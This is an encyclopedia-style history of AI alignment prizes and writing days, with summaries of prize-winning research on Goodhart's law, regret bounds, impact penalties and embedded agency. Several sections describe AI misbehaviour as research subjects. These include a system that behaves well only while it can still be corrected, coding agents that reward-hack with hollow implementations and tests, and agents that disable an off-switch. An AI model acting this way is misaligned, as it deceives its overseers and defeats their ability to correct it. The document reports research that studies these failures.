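# Prizes, writing days and contests on the AI Alignment Forum

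## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of the early work on it appeared in blog posts and forum discussions, often by people without an academic post in the subject. From 2017 onwards, several members of that community tried to encourage more of this work with cash prizes, days set aside for writing, and contests on specific problems. The first of these efforts was the AI Alignment Prize, which ran for four rounds between November 2017 and December 2018.

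The organisers announced the prize on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI where anyone can sign up and post. Specialists had a smaller site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studied the theory of alignment. The LessWrong team replaced that site with the AI Alignment Forum, which restricts membership and whose posts also appear on LessWrong. The new forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched fully on 29 October 2018, so only the last of the prize's four rounds overlapped with it.

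### Rules and rounds

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two regular LessWrong writers, organised the prize. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, funded it and made the final decision in the first round. No organisation backed them. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment first published online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. Entries could be any length. The organisers promised between one and five awards, with at least $2,500 for the winner, and said the judging would be subjective. People who submitted early might get feedback in time to improve their entries.

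The prize accepted technical and philosophical work on AI alignment, as well as strategic research on the surrounding social, economic and political questions. The organisers excluded general AI research and research on the dangers of existing machine-learning systems, unless it was relevant to future systems smarter than people. The prize was therefore an open call, a contest that accepts any good work on a broad subject, rather than one that sets a defined question and states what would count against an answer.

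Within days, readers pointed out some problems with that format. One suggested that the organisers name a few varied existing articles that would have made the shortlist, since otherwise nobody could tell what they wanted. Another was unsure whether writing an entry would be a good use of time, and proposed an easy first step in which people only registered an interest. A third noticed that late entries could borrow from early ones, which gave entrants a reason to hold back ideas that others could have used. The suggested remedy was for Christiano to promise extra credit to anyone whose entry a later entrant had built on. The organisers did not include any of these suggestions in the next round's rules.

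The round drew over 40 entries, ranging from decision-theory papers to Google documents and a personal blog that its owner revived for the occasion after four years. One entrant proposed raising AI agents in a simulated world and letting only the best-behaved into the real one. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) declared the prize a success, tripled the pool to $15,000 and named six winners, one more than the rules provided for. They also doubled the guaranteed minimum for the next round to $10,000, with at least $5,000 for first place.

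The second round drew 37 entries, and the organisers again paid more than they had promised. For the third, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) kept the same minimum sums but relaxed the date rule to allow anything posted since 1 January 2018 that its author had not already submitted. The number of entries still fell to 12, and the organisers paid exactly the $10,000 minimum, split between two people. The fourth round had slightly different rules and ran much longer, from mid-July to the end of the year. It drew ten entries. *Announcement*, the post that named the fourth round's winners, announced that the prize was closing "for now" because participation had slowed from round to round.

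| Round | Period | Entries | Paid | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 Nov to 31 Dec 2017 | over 40 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant $5,000; Tobias Baumann, Vanessa Kosoy, John Maxwell, Alex Mennen and Caspar Oesterheld $2,000 each |
| 2 | 15 Jan to 1 Apr 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter $5,000; Garrabrant $4,000; Stuart Armstrong $3,000; Kosoy $2,000; Alex Zhu $1,000 |
| 3 | 15 Apr to 30 Jun 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | Kosoy $7,500; Alexander Turner $2,500 |
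| 4 | 15 Jul to 31 Dec 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | Turner $7,500; Abram Demski and Garrabrant $7,500 jointly; Ryan Carey $2,500; Wei Dai $2,500 |

The four payments add up to $60,000. LessWrong's wiki page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives the total as $50,000, but its figures for each round also add up to $60,000, so the lower total is probably an addition error.

### Why the organisers stopped

Slepnev wrote in the discussion under the closing post that he had suggested cancelling the prize and the others had agreed. He did not enjoy working on a project that was not growing, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow. He thought novelty had brought people to the first two rounds and had then worn off, leaving a prize that offered little money or prestige.

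He thought prestige mattered more than money. "Nobody will do good AI safety work just for a chance at 5K dollars," he wrote, and he expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. Prestige was harder to supply, "unless you have a stash of it somewhere". A contest with fewer entrants also confers less prestige, so it draws even fewer the next time. The organisers had tried to protect the prize's prestige from the start. When a reader asked for links to all the first-round entries, the organisers declined, because much of the prize's value lay in drawing attention to the winners alone.

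One commenter challenged Slepnev's reasoning, arguing that fewer entries give each entrant a better chance, so the number should settle above zero. If a round produced nothing worth rewarding, the organisers could cancel the prize then and lose very little. On this view, the last two rounds were a reasonable steady state for a prize of that size, and the first two had raised expectations too high. The figures support Slepnev, at least on how weakly money attracted entries. The payout rose from less than $375 per entry in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth, yet entries still fell. The comparison is rough, because later entrants faced stronger competition and nobody knew in advance that the fourth pool would reach $20,000. But entrants did know the guaranteed minimum and could see that entries were falling, and this did not bring them back.

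Everitt, who won first prize in the second round, agreed with an earlier winner that the recognition was worth more than the money. A second-round entrant said the prize had prompted their first real effort on alignment, and was confident that the money was not the reason. The entrant guessed that the contest had signalled that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs.

Another participant in the closing discussion still considered the prize a good way to spend money and said its main drawback was the time it took. A reader asked whose time, but got no clear answer. According to LessWrong, the two bottlenecks were the organisers' time and the lack of prestige. The first seems plausible, since a few volunteers read every submission and wrote individual feedback by email.

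### The dispute over counterfactual work

A disagreement about what the prize was for lay behind the falling numbers. The first announcement said the aim was to encourage "more and better work", which could be taken as a promise to pay for counterfactual work, meaning work that nobody would have done, or not as soon, without the prize. But when a professional asked under that announcement whether to hold back for newcomers, the organisers replied that they certainly did not want to exclude experts. Another reader had already asked what chance anybody else would have if professionals entered.

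In the second round, first prize went to Everitt and Hutter for a paper surveying ways a learning agent's goals can go wrong. A commenter objected that the paper, at 67 pages, must have been in progress well before the round opened, and that paying for it did not prompt any additional work.

Christiano, who funded the prize, replied that his long-term aim was a world in which good alignment work reliably gets paid for and the people who do it have plenty of money. Restricting awards to work that would not have happened without the prize would save some money, but he would be keeping money that would otherwise go to a researcher. He also thought the restriction would create "pretty crappy" incentives. Nobody can observe what a winner would have done without the prize, so every entrant would have to present their work as caused by it, and the judges would reward the most plausible story. He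 already wished there were less pressure of that kind.

Several others took his side, for different reasons. One compared the matter to training a forecaster. Forecasters become well calibrated, so that events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, by maximising an overall accuracy score and learning from poor calibration. Similarly, the commenter argued, a prize should reward output and treat the counterfactual question as information. Another argued that a prize meant to raise the field's standing needs people to trust that usefulness decides the winners, whatever prompted the work. A more hesitant supporter thought an ideal prize would select for both quality and counterfactual effect, and that it was worth spending an hour or two thinking about how to do so, but preferred to reward quality alone until somebody had an answer.

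The objector then narrowed the complaint, saying only that this winner was far over the line and not a borderline case. When asked for a rule that would draw the line, the objector declined to suggest one, because entrants would learn to satisfy the letter of any explicit rule, and preferred to leave such decisions to the judges' unwritten discretion. Since even the objector did not want a test for counterfactual impact, the remaining complaint was about the judges' taste, and Christiano had already explained why his differed.

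By the end of the fourth round, critics had shifted their attention from a single paper to the whole list of winners. One reader had come to feel that submitting was pointless because the awards went mostly to established people who would have done the work anyway. This reader argued that after the first round, the prize had come to reward the best recent work on alignment without leading to any new work. Two others shared the impression. A commenter who worked on LessWrong went through the awards and could find no winner with a full-time project outside alignment; all of them either worked on alignment for a living or had enough financial support to give it their full attention for the prize. The same commenter had not entered because producing something that might win would have taken about a month.

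The awards were concentrated, as Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner had a part in eight of the seventeen. Those eight account for $38,000 of the $60,000, counting all of the prize that Garrabrant shared with Demski. But Turner disputed the description of the winners as people with nothing else to do. He had developed his third-round entry in his spare time while researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and he worked as a teaching assistant during the school year because he had no research funding. He estimated that the entry took perhaps five to ten hours a week over a few months. For a follow-up post, he found the main idea after about five hours of thought on a flight, then spent three hours formalising it and five on presentation. So a person with other duties could win. However, Turner had also developed the idea for an application to a research centre and as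 a course project, so it is doubtful that the prize was his motive.

Only a handful of people said directly what the prize had caused. Garrabrant reported that his winning first-round post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20 per cent written, and that he would probably not have finished it otherwise. He added that writing it got him started on publishing and led to his later posts. Kosoy thought that without the prize she probably would not have written her third-round essay on her research agenda, or would have written it much later, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems and the contest seemed a suitable place for an exception. Both worked at MIRI by then, so the prize did not bring them into the field, but it did affect what they wrote up and when, which benefited people who wanted to read their work.

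The first round did attract newcomers, including the owner of the dormant blog and an entrant who thanked the organisers for prompting him to write down an idea he had been thinking about for months. Neither won. A commenter under the closing post suspected that about thirty people, roughly the difference in entries between the first round and the last, had entered once and given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were. This commenter had felt the same discouragement in the second round and would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motive. Another commenter had considered writing more in the hope of winning some of the money, but wrote nothing extra.

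The commenter who gave the most developed defence of the prize accepted nearly all of this but drew the opposite conclusion. The commenter conceded that giving top researchers money for work they would have done anyway is, by itself, "burning cash". But if a small number of people produce most of the valuable research, a new prize should be expected to reward the same few until other able people notice that the money is dependable and put in the effort to reach that level, which could easily take more than a year. Expecting outsiders to beat the best current work within six months assumes both that alignment is fairly easy and that the talent for it is widespread. The commenter therefore argued that a funder should commit in advance to giving awards for a substantial period, so that someone whose idea needs six months of work can count on a reward at the end. The commenter admitted that such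 a commitment takes a lot of money and trust. The AI Alignment Prize never tested the theory, since each announcement committed the organisers to only one round and the series ended after little more than a year.

### Proposals for a better prize

Participants in the closing discussion proposed several prize designs. The simplest was to accept nominations, so that authors would not have to enter their own work. One entrant who had missed the last deadline thought a contest every two years would work better.

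One commenter proposed a more ambitious plan, in which a fund would replace rounds and pay out whenever a piece of work passed a subjective quality threshold. If the prizes were large and regular enough, a productive researcher could live on them. The commenter thought that larger sums had not yet had a fair trial. A later comment, apparently from the same person, split the plan into two prizes. One would raise the field's prestige, like the well-known awards in other sciences. The other would run continuously for people without conventional funding, and would subtract from each award any salary or grant the recipient had already received for the work. This is the only proposal in the discussion that addresses the objection about salaried researchers without asking anyone to prove what they would have done without the prize, because it relies on records of pay rather than on motives.

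Others doubted that a competition was the right approach. The exchange with Turner and others persuaded one participant that the money would do more good by bringing new people in, and that beginners need small, gradual rewards, such as a flat subsidy for studying, rather than the single high-stakes attempt a contest offers. Another thought AI safety camps, short programmes in which newcomers work on research together, had been significantly more effective than the prize, but gave no figures.

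Since beginners learn fastest from someone experienced, several people suggested paying mentors too. A mentor might receive a smaller award when a newcomer's entry won, or past winners might become ineligible for further prizes and instead receive a share of their students' winnings. Others objected that mentors were already the scarcest resource in the field. Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, believed that most people able to mentor were already doing so, and another commenter warned that paying them to do more would take time from their research. Suggested alternatives were to have each mentor take on a team, let beginners help one another, or borrow teachers of general research skills from other disciplines. Kosoy offered to mentor for about four hours a week, and when she asked how to let people know, readers told her to write a post.

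Mowshowitz had promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month and had asked people to pester him if he didn't. They did so repeatedly, and he once replied that he had put a reminder in his calendar. A reader who had looked through his posts since January later asked whether the piece had been published, and nobody supplied a link. No write-up has come to light since, so Slepnev's scattered comments are the fullest account by an organiser of why the prize ended.

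### Christiano's prize for criticism

While the second round was open, Christiano also ran a much narrower contest, the "Prize for probable problems" (2018). He offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment, iterated amplification, would fail. In this approach, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system. A new system learns to reproduce the team's answers, and copies of it then assist the person in the next cycle. The hope is that the system becomes more capable with each cycle while its goals stay close to the person's, and a critic could win by showing how this could fail. One objection earned $5,000. The contest also drew a submission from at least one person who had never entered the AI Alignment Prize, a doctoral student who regretted that the larger prize had ended.

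## What the prize-winning entries argued

Much of the prize-winning work dealt with the consequences of giving an AI system a stand-in for what people want, such as a score or a reward signal. People use a stand-in because they cannot write down exactly what they want, and the system then pursues the stand-in instead.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which won first prize in the first round, starts from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Garrabrant argued that at least four different mechanisms cause such collapses. Mowshowitz and colleagues chose the post because it divided a familiar law in a new way.

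Readers supplied most of the post's best examples in the comments. Suppose a basketball scout uses height as a proxy, a measurable stand-in, for ability. In the regressional form, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for noise. Height helps, but the best player of the time was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse. In the extremal form, very high scores come from unusual circumstances where the proxy no longer tracks the goal in the same way. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

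The causal form occurs when somebody raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a coach puts the whole team in high heels. The adversarial form requires a second party with different aims, who learns which proxy the scout uses and exploits it. For example, players who want contracts exaggerate their height. Garrabrant's most serious example of this form is an AI system that behaves well while people can still correct it and acts on other goals once they cannot.

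The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let V be the true value of an option, X the noise, and U = V + X the score. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, both with mean zero and the same variance, then on average half of any score is noise. An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The general formula is:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

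If the noise had three times the variance of the true value, the option that scores 4 would be worth 1 on average. But the expected value still rises with the score, so the top-scoring option remains the right choice, and the only mistake is to expect it to be worth 4. Garrabrant therefore considered this the most benign form. It is also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all.

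*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the forms simple mathematical models and splits three of them further. An extremal failure can arise because a rule learned from ordinary cases was only an approximation, or because the world works differently beyond some threshold. Causal failures differ by where the person intervenes, and in the crudest case a teacher simply changes the grades. The cobra effect is an adversarial failure, named after a perhaps legendary episode in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Manheim entered the paper in the prize's second round but did not win.

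The categories later helped to explain an experiment on language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and proxy reward models learned to imitate its scores. When the experimenters optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed the curve d(α − β log d), where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. Regressional failure alone could not produce the fall, because under the formula above the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. The paper attributes the fall, and most of the β term, to extremal failure. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which holds in its training data but not for the very long answers that optimisation eventually produces. The experimenters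 thought their models too weak for adversarial failure and warned that the curves might break down for more capable ones, a warning that matters more for the models of 2026.

Later mathematics has made the regressional form look less benign, because noise alone can ruin a selection, even without a change of circumstances or an adversary. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens as selection becomes stricter. If the error is independent of the true value and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, the expected true value grows without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound. If the error has much heavier tails than the true value, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error, and the expected true value falls back to the average. The reward models examined in the paper appeared to be light-tailed, but future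 ones may not be. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that this does not change the kind of failure when both the goal and the error have light tails. It also constructs a case with a heavy-tailed error in which too much optimisation does harm.

One critic on LessWrong objected that Goodhart's original law was not about the regressional form, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category and is defined by agents, while the others are defined statistically. The critic had no better scheme. Garrabrant had already called the adversarial form the main mechanism behind the original law, and Manheim replied that their paper described it as less clear than the others and in need of more work.

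Researchers still use the scheme. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies it to coding agents that score well without doing the task properly, and classifies 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations as extremal failures. It also gives an AI example of the causal form, which Garrabrant could not think of a good one for in the original post. Unit tests, small programs that check other code, are usually a sign of careful development, but an agent that writes passing tests without that care leaves the code no better.

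Garrabrant's remedy for extremal failure was to pick an option with a high score, but not so high that it leads to unfamiliar conditions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports a similar idea with a theorem. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. An agent with suitably limited capabilities, however, can use a modest proxy to improve on present performance.

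### Alignment as a regret bound

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, which won the third round, proposed looking for theorems that would guarantee that a learning system serves its user well. Her central tool is the regret bound. Regret is the difference between the reward a learner receives and the reward it would have received by following the best strategy from the start.

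If one slot machine pays a dollar 60 per cent of the time and another pays a dollar 50 per cent of the time, somebody who knew this would play the better machine a thousand times and earn $600 on average. A learner has to try both. If it plays the worse machine 300 times out of the thousand, it earns $570 on average, and its regret is the $30 difference. A regret bound is a proof that regret will stay below a stated limit in every environment of a given class. For slot machines, known algorithms keep regret roughly proportional to the square root of the number of plays, so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero.

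If the payout is whatever the user really values, low regret means that the system serves the user almost as well as one that had understood both the user and the world from the beginning, which is close to what people mean by alignment. Researchers who state the problem this way must also set out their assumptions, such as which environments the guarantee covers and what the system can learn from the person. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, the interviewer, Will Petillo, makes a related case for precision. He argues that when people discuss an AI system's "goals" or "understanding" in everyday language, their disagreements become a clash of intuitions that nobody can settle.

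Alignment is harder than playing slot machines for two reasons. The first is that a learner can recover from a bad play on a slot machine, but the real world contains traps, which are actions that nobody can undo. A learner cannot discover by trial and error that an action is fatal. In the first round, Kosoy won for work on delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand decisions to an adviser who knows how to avoid the traps. Kosoy proved performance bounds for this setup.

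The second obstacle is that standard bounds usually assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right, which is unrealistic when the world is far more complicated than the learner. Kosoy addresses this with a framework called infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each decision a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and the agent prepares for the worst of them. A hypothesis can therefore be right about one part of the world and leave the rest open. In her master's thesis, Kosoy analysed regret for an infra-Bayesian version of a generalised slot-machine problem. She thought the work mattered mainly because it increased confidence that the approach is viable. That is a modest claim for a programme that set out in 2018 to put alignment on a mathematical footing, and the slot-machine problem is still much simpler than a person's real preferences.

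Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised the essay for explaining why Kosoy works on the problems she does, concretely enough for others to disagree productively. Much of the effort since then has gone into preparing others to contribute to the agenda, which later had its own prize. The *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List* includes technical papers on reinforcement learning from 2005 to 2023. The recorded course *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment* appeared in October 2025, with homework for people who want to join the research but lack the background. Its organisers had no plans to repeat it.

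### Penalising impact

Turner assumed that designers would get the goal wrong and asked how to keep a system from doing lasting damage before they could correct it. Earlier researchers had measured an agent's impact by how much it changed the state of the world. Turner objected that a bomb in an empty desert changes a great deal without mattering to anyone, and argued that the measure should reflect whether people can still get what they want. In *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, joint winner of the fourth round, he therefore penalised an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of other goals. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, probably including the correct goal that the designers failed to specify.

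The method, AUP for short, starts with a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could still collect towards that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward is then its ordinary reward minus λ × Penalty / Scale. Scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

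Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and that after doing nothing the agent could collect 10 towards the first and 6 towards the second. Pushing a crate into a corner would leave it with 9 and 2, a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5. Walking round the crate would leave it with 10 and 5, a penalty of 1. Each penalty is divided by the scale, 16, and multiplied by λ, 0.67, so the push reduces the agent's reward by about 0.21 and the detour reduces it by about 0.04. The agent has been told nothing about crates, but if both routes earn the same ordinary reward, it takes the detour.

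The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would permit the agent to disable its off-switch. If people are about to shut the agent down, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its abilities by comparison.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested the method in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves from square to square. It compared the method with an ordinary learner and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

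| World | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase for the reward, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
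| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough. To pass Correction, the agent must accept shutdown and leave its task unfinished, and only a version that looked several steps ahead did so. Under the formula as it stands, disabling the switch immediately looks almost the same as doing nothing on the first move, because an agent that does nothing can still disable the switch on its second. In the paper's example, disabling the switch immediately incurs a penalty of 1, but comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250 at the discount rate used in the experiments. The look-ahead version imagines doing nothing for several more steps, by which time the agent that disabled the switch is still running and the one that did nothing is off.

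The experimenters also conceded that relative reachability would probably pass all five tests if it measured change in the same way, so the table is better evidence for those design choices than for the idea of preserving abilities. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to larger worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects.

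Turner's expectations fell over the same years. His first post on the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, offered "a closed-form solution to low impact" and major steps towards neutralising an AI system's drive to protect itself and acquire resources. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka's explanation of a grant to Turner. Habryka expected very little progress on the core problems from this line of work and endorsed only the way Turner went about it. Turner also came to think that if people can build powerful AI but cannot align it, low-impact agents help only while everybody uses them, and the first person to set the penalty too low causes a catastrophe.

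By October 2024 Turner thought the work had not yet mattered for advanced AI. He had expected agents trained from scratch in simulated worlds, but the field had turned to language models, which can already infer that somebody who wants a clean room does not want broken vases. He had also added a warning to the winning post, because it treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, which he now considers a misconception. He still hoped that AUP might one day make AI agents check with people before drastic actions, though he allowed that simply asking them to do so might work as well. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers.

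### Agents inside their world

Turner's formula, like most theory of rational agents, treats the agent as separate from its environment, sending out actions and receiving observations and rewards. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) examines what goes wrong when that separation doesn't hold. It began as the series of posts that won the other first prize in the fourth round.

"Embedded Agency" contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Marcus Hutter's mathematical model AIXI describes an ideal agent of this kind. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the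 highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so it cannot be part of any of the worlds it considers. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, which leads to four problems.

The first is how Emmy can choose at all. Alexei compares what would happen under each action, but Emmy's action is a fact about the world that she may be able to predict. If she is certain that she will not take an action, the probability of any outcome given that action is zero divided by zero.

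Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a $5 and a $10 note to show how difficulty reasoning about actions it will not take can lead a program to choose badly. The program looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Consider the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the program could prove this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false premise is always true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the program can prove that. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof it was looking for and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit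 that they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to a proof, but the underlying difficulty does not depend on that detail.

The second problem is that Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of complete hypotheses and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, but Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about a world that contains her. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to solve this problem.

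The third problem, robust delegation, arises when Emmy improves herself or builds a more intelligent successor. She has all the power while she decides what to build, but little afterwards. The successor must respect her wishes even though she is less intelligent than it is, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Goodhart's law applies here too, because Emmy can give her successor only an approximation of what she wants.

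The fourth problem is that parts of Emmy may have aims that differ from her own. A powerful search for solutions may produce something that itself searches for solutions, but with a different aim. For example, a part of her that cares only about making money might suggest plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money. Researchers soon took up this problem under the name mesa-optimisation. Demski and Garrabrant offered no solution to any of the four problems and regarded them as aspects of one confusion, so their work is best judged as a statement of what a theory of real agents would have to explain.

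### Other winners

Tobias Baumann, a first-round winner, proposed giving an AI system an extra, unimportant "surrogate" goal, so that anyone threatening the system would target that goal instead of something people value. Everitt and Hutter's survey listed sources of misalignment and described ways to remove each one. Caspar Oesterheld, another first-round winner, studied which theories of rational choice a system would end up following if it learned from rewards or based its decisions on a betting market.

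## The writing days of 2018 and 2019

The AI Alignment Prize paid people for work they had already finished. The organisers of the MIRI Summer Fellows Program instead gave people who were mostly new to alignment research a full day to write and publish posts.

MIRI had run the programme every summer since 2015 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. In 2018 they offered 20 to 24 people a free 18-day stay in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*. MIRI staff interviewed the finalists. Fellows learned CFAR's techniques, practised forecasting the development of AI, and took crash courses in decision theory, reflection (how a system can reason about itself) and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements). One reader wanted to attend, but the dates clashed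 with the main machine-learning conferences.

CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* invited mathematicians and programmers to a retreat at Bodega Bay, on the Californian coast, with free food and lodging. The program put more weight on "deconfusion", the skill of noticing gaps in an argument that feels complete. CFAR's *August Newsletter* reported that the 31 fellows also attempted their own research and heard Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch describe theirs.

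### A day to publish

The first writing day was 10 July 2018, the day the AI Alignment Forum opened in beta. Readers of *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* asked why so many posts had suddenly appeared. Someone who had visited the fellows that day explained that the aim was to help them become able "to just sit down and turn an idea into a blogpost". The previous year's fellows had produced "approximately two" posts. This time there were 28, which surprised the organisers. They had wanted all the posts to go up at once so that fellows could comment on one another's work, but the fellows did this less than the organisers had hoped.

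The second writing day took place on 22 August 2019. Ben Pace of the LessWrong team counted 34 posts published in under 24 hours, though the list he later compiled has 32 besides his own announcement. About two dozen people, several of them staff, wrote those 32, so perhaps a third of the fellows published nothing.

LessWrong normally received five or six posts a day, and readers complained in both years that they could not keep up. In the comments on Pace's *Announcement: Writing Day Today (Thursday)* (2019), one regular commenter described jumping from post to post without properly thinking about any of them, and feeling anxious about welcoming so many newcomers under time pressure. The commenter expected worse comments as a result, and suggested warning the fellows that they would get less attention than usual, so that this would not discourage them from posting again.

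Pace agreed that spreading the posts out would be better for readers, but the day was meant for the writers. Many of them were nervous about publishing, and he thought a delay would spoil the practice, like waiting a week to send an email you're worried about. The programme was also too close to its end for a second writing day. Another reader proposed that each fellow toss a coin to decide whether to publish that day or the next, which would have halved the number of posts per day with almost no downside.

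Pace's own remedy was a series of roundups that each highlighted a few posts again. The first two covered nine posts. In *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #2* he recommended a post by a fellow who had set out to defend a standard academic theory of rational choice. While writing it, the fellow realised that alignment researchers were instead asking what decision procedure to program into an AI system. The post was of little use to specialists, as its writer partly admitted, but it shows the kind of learning the day was meant to produce.

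Four of the nine posts featured in the roundups still have scores below the median for the day, and the most successful post appeared in neither.

### How readers scored the posts

Karma, the score a post receives from readers' votes, varied widely between posts in both years. The figures below are LessWrong karma, taken from the lists in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019).

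| Writing day | Posts listed | Lowest | Median | Highest | Scores as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2018 | 28 | 6 | 15.5 | 87 | 8 November 2025 |
| 22 August 2019 | 32 | 9 | 23 | 165 | 17 November 2025 |

Two posts by Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who later joined OpenAI, received nearly a quarter of all the karma on the 2019 list. The two highest-scoring posts from 2018 were by Garrabrant and Demski, established MIRI researchers who already had an audience.

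Karma measures approval among the people who voted, not whether an argument is correct or whether anybody used it. It is also a poor guide to how much discussion a post drew. A 2019 post about values under which no number of small harms adds up to a great one has a score of only 19 but drew 29 comments. Scores also depend on who votes. "Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment" and "Actually updating" have 57 and 56 on LessWrong. On the AI Alignment Forum's version of Pace's list, which counts only members' votes, they had 31 and 14 at the end of October 2025.

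MIRI chose its highlights differently. Those in its *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) included "Conceptual problems with utility functions", which has a score of 22 and whose author followed it with a second attempt to explain the same point. In 2019, MIRI highlighted both of Kokotajlo's posts and one by Evan Hubinger that scored 47.

### Commitment races

The highest-scoring post from either day, Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), concerns a danger that arises when clever agents bargain. The game of chicken shows how it works. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. With some illustrative payoffs, A's first and B's second:

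| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A throws the steering wheel out of the window and B sees it, B has to choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing. B swerves, and A gets 1. But B can do the same to A, so each driver wants to commit first. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash and each gets −10. Assuming both would swerve if nobody committed, throwing out the wheel is worthwhile as long as the chance that the other driver does so at the same moment is below one in ten.

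Kokotajlo argued that any agent that chooses purely by expected consequences is open to this trap. Such an agent is a bully because it will threaten anyone likely to give in, and a coward because it gives in to credible threats regardless of how they came about. Concern for reputation usually keeps both tendencies in check, since someone who hands over their lunch money today will face more bullies tomorrow, but it may fail to do so when the stakes are high enough.

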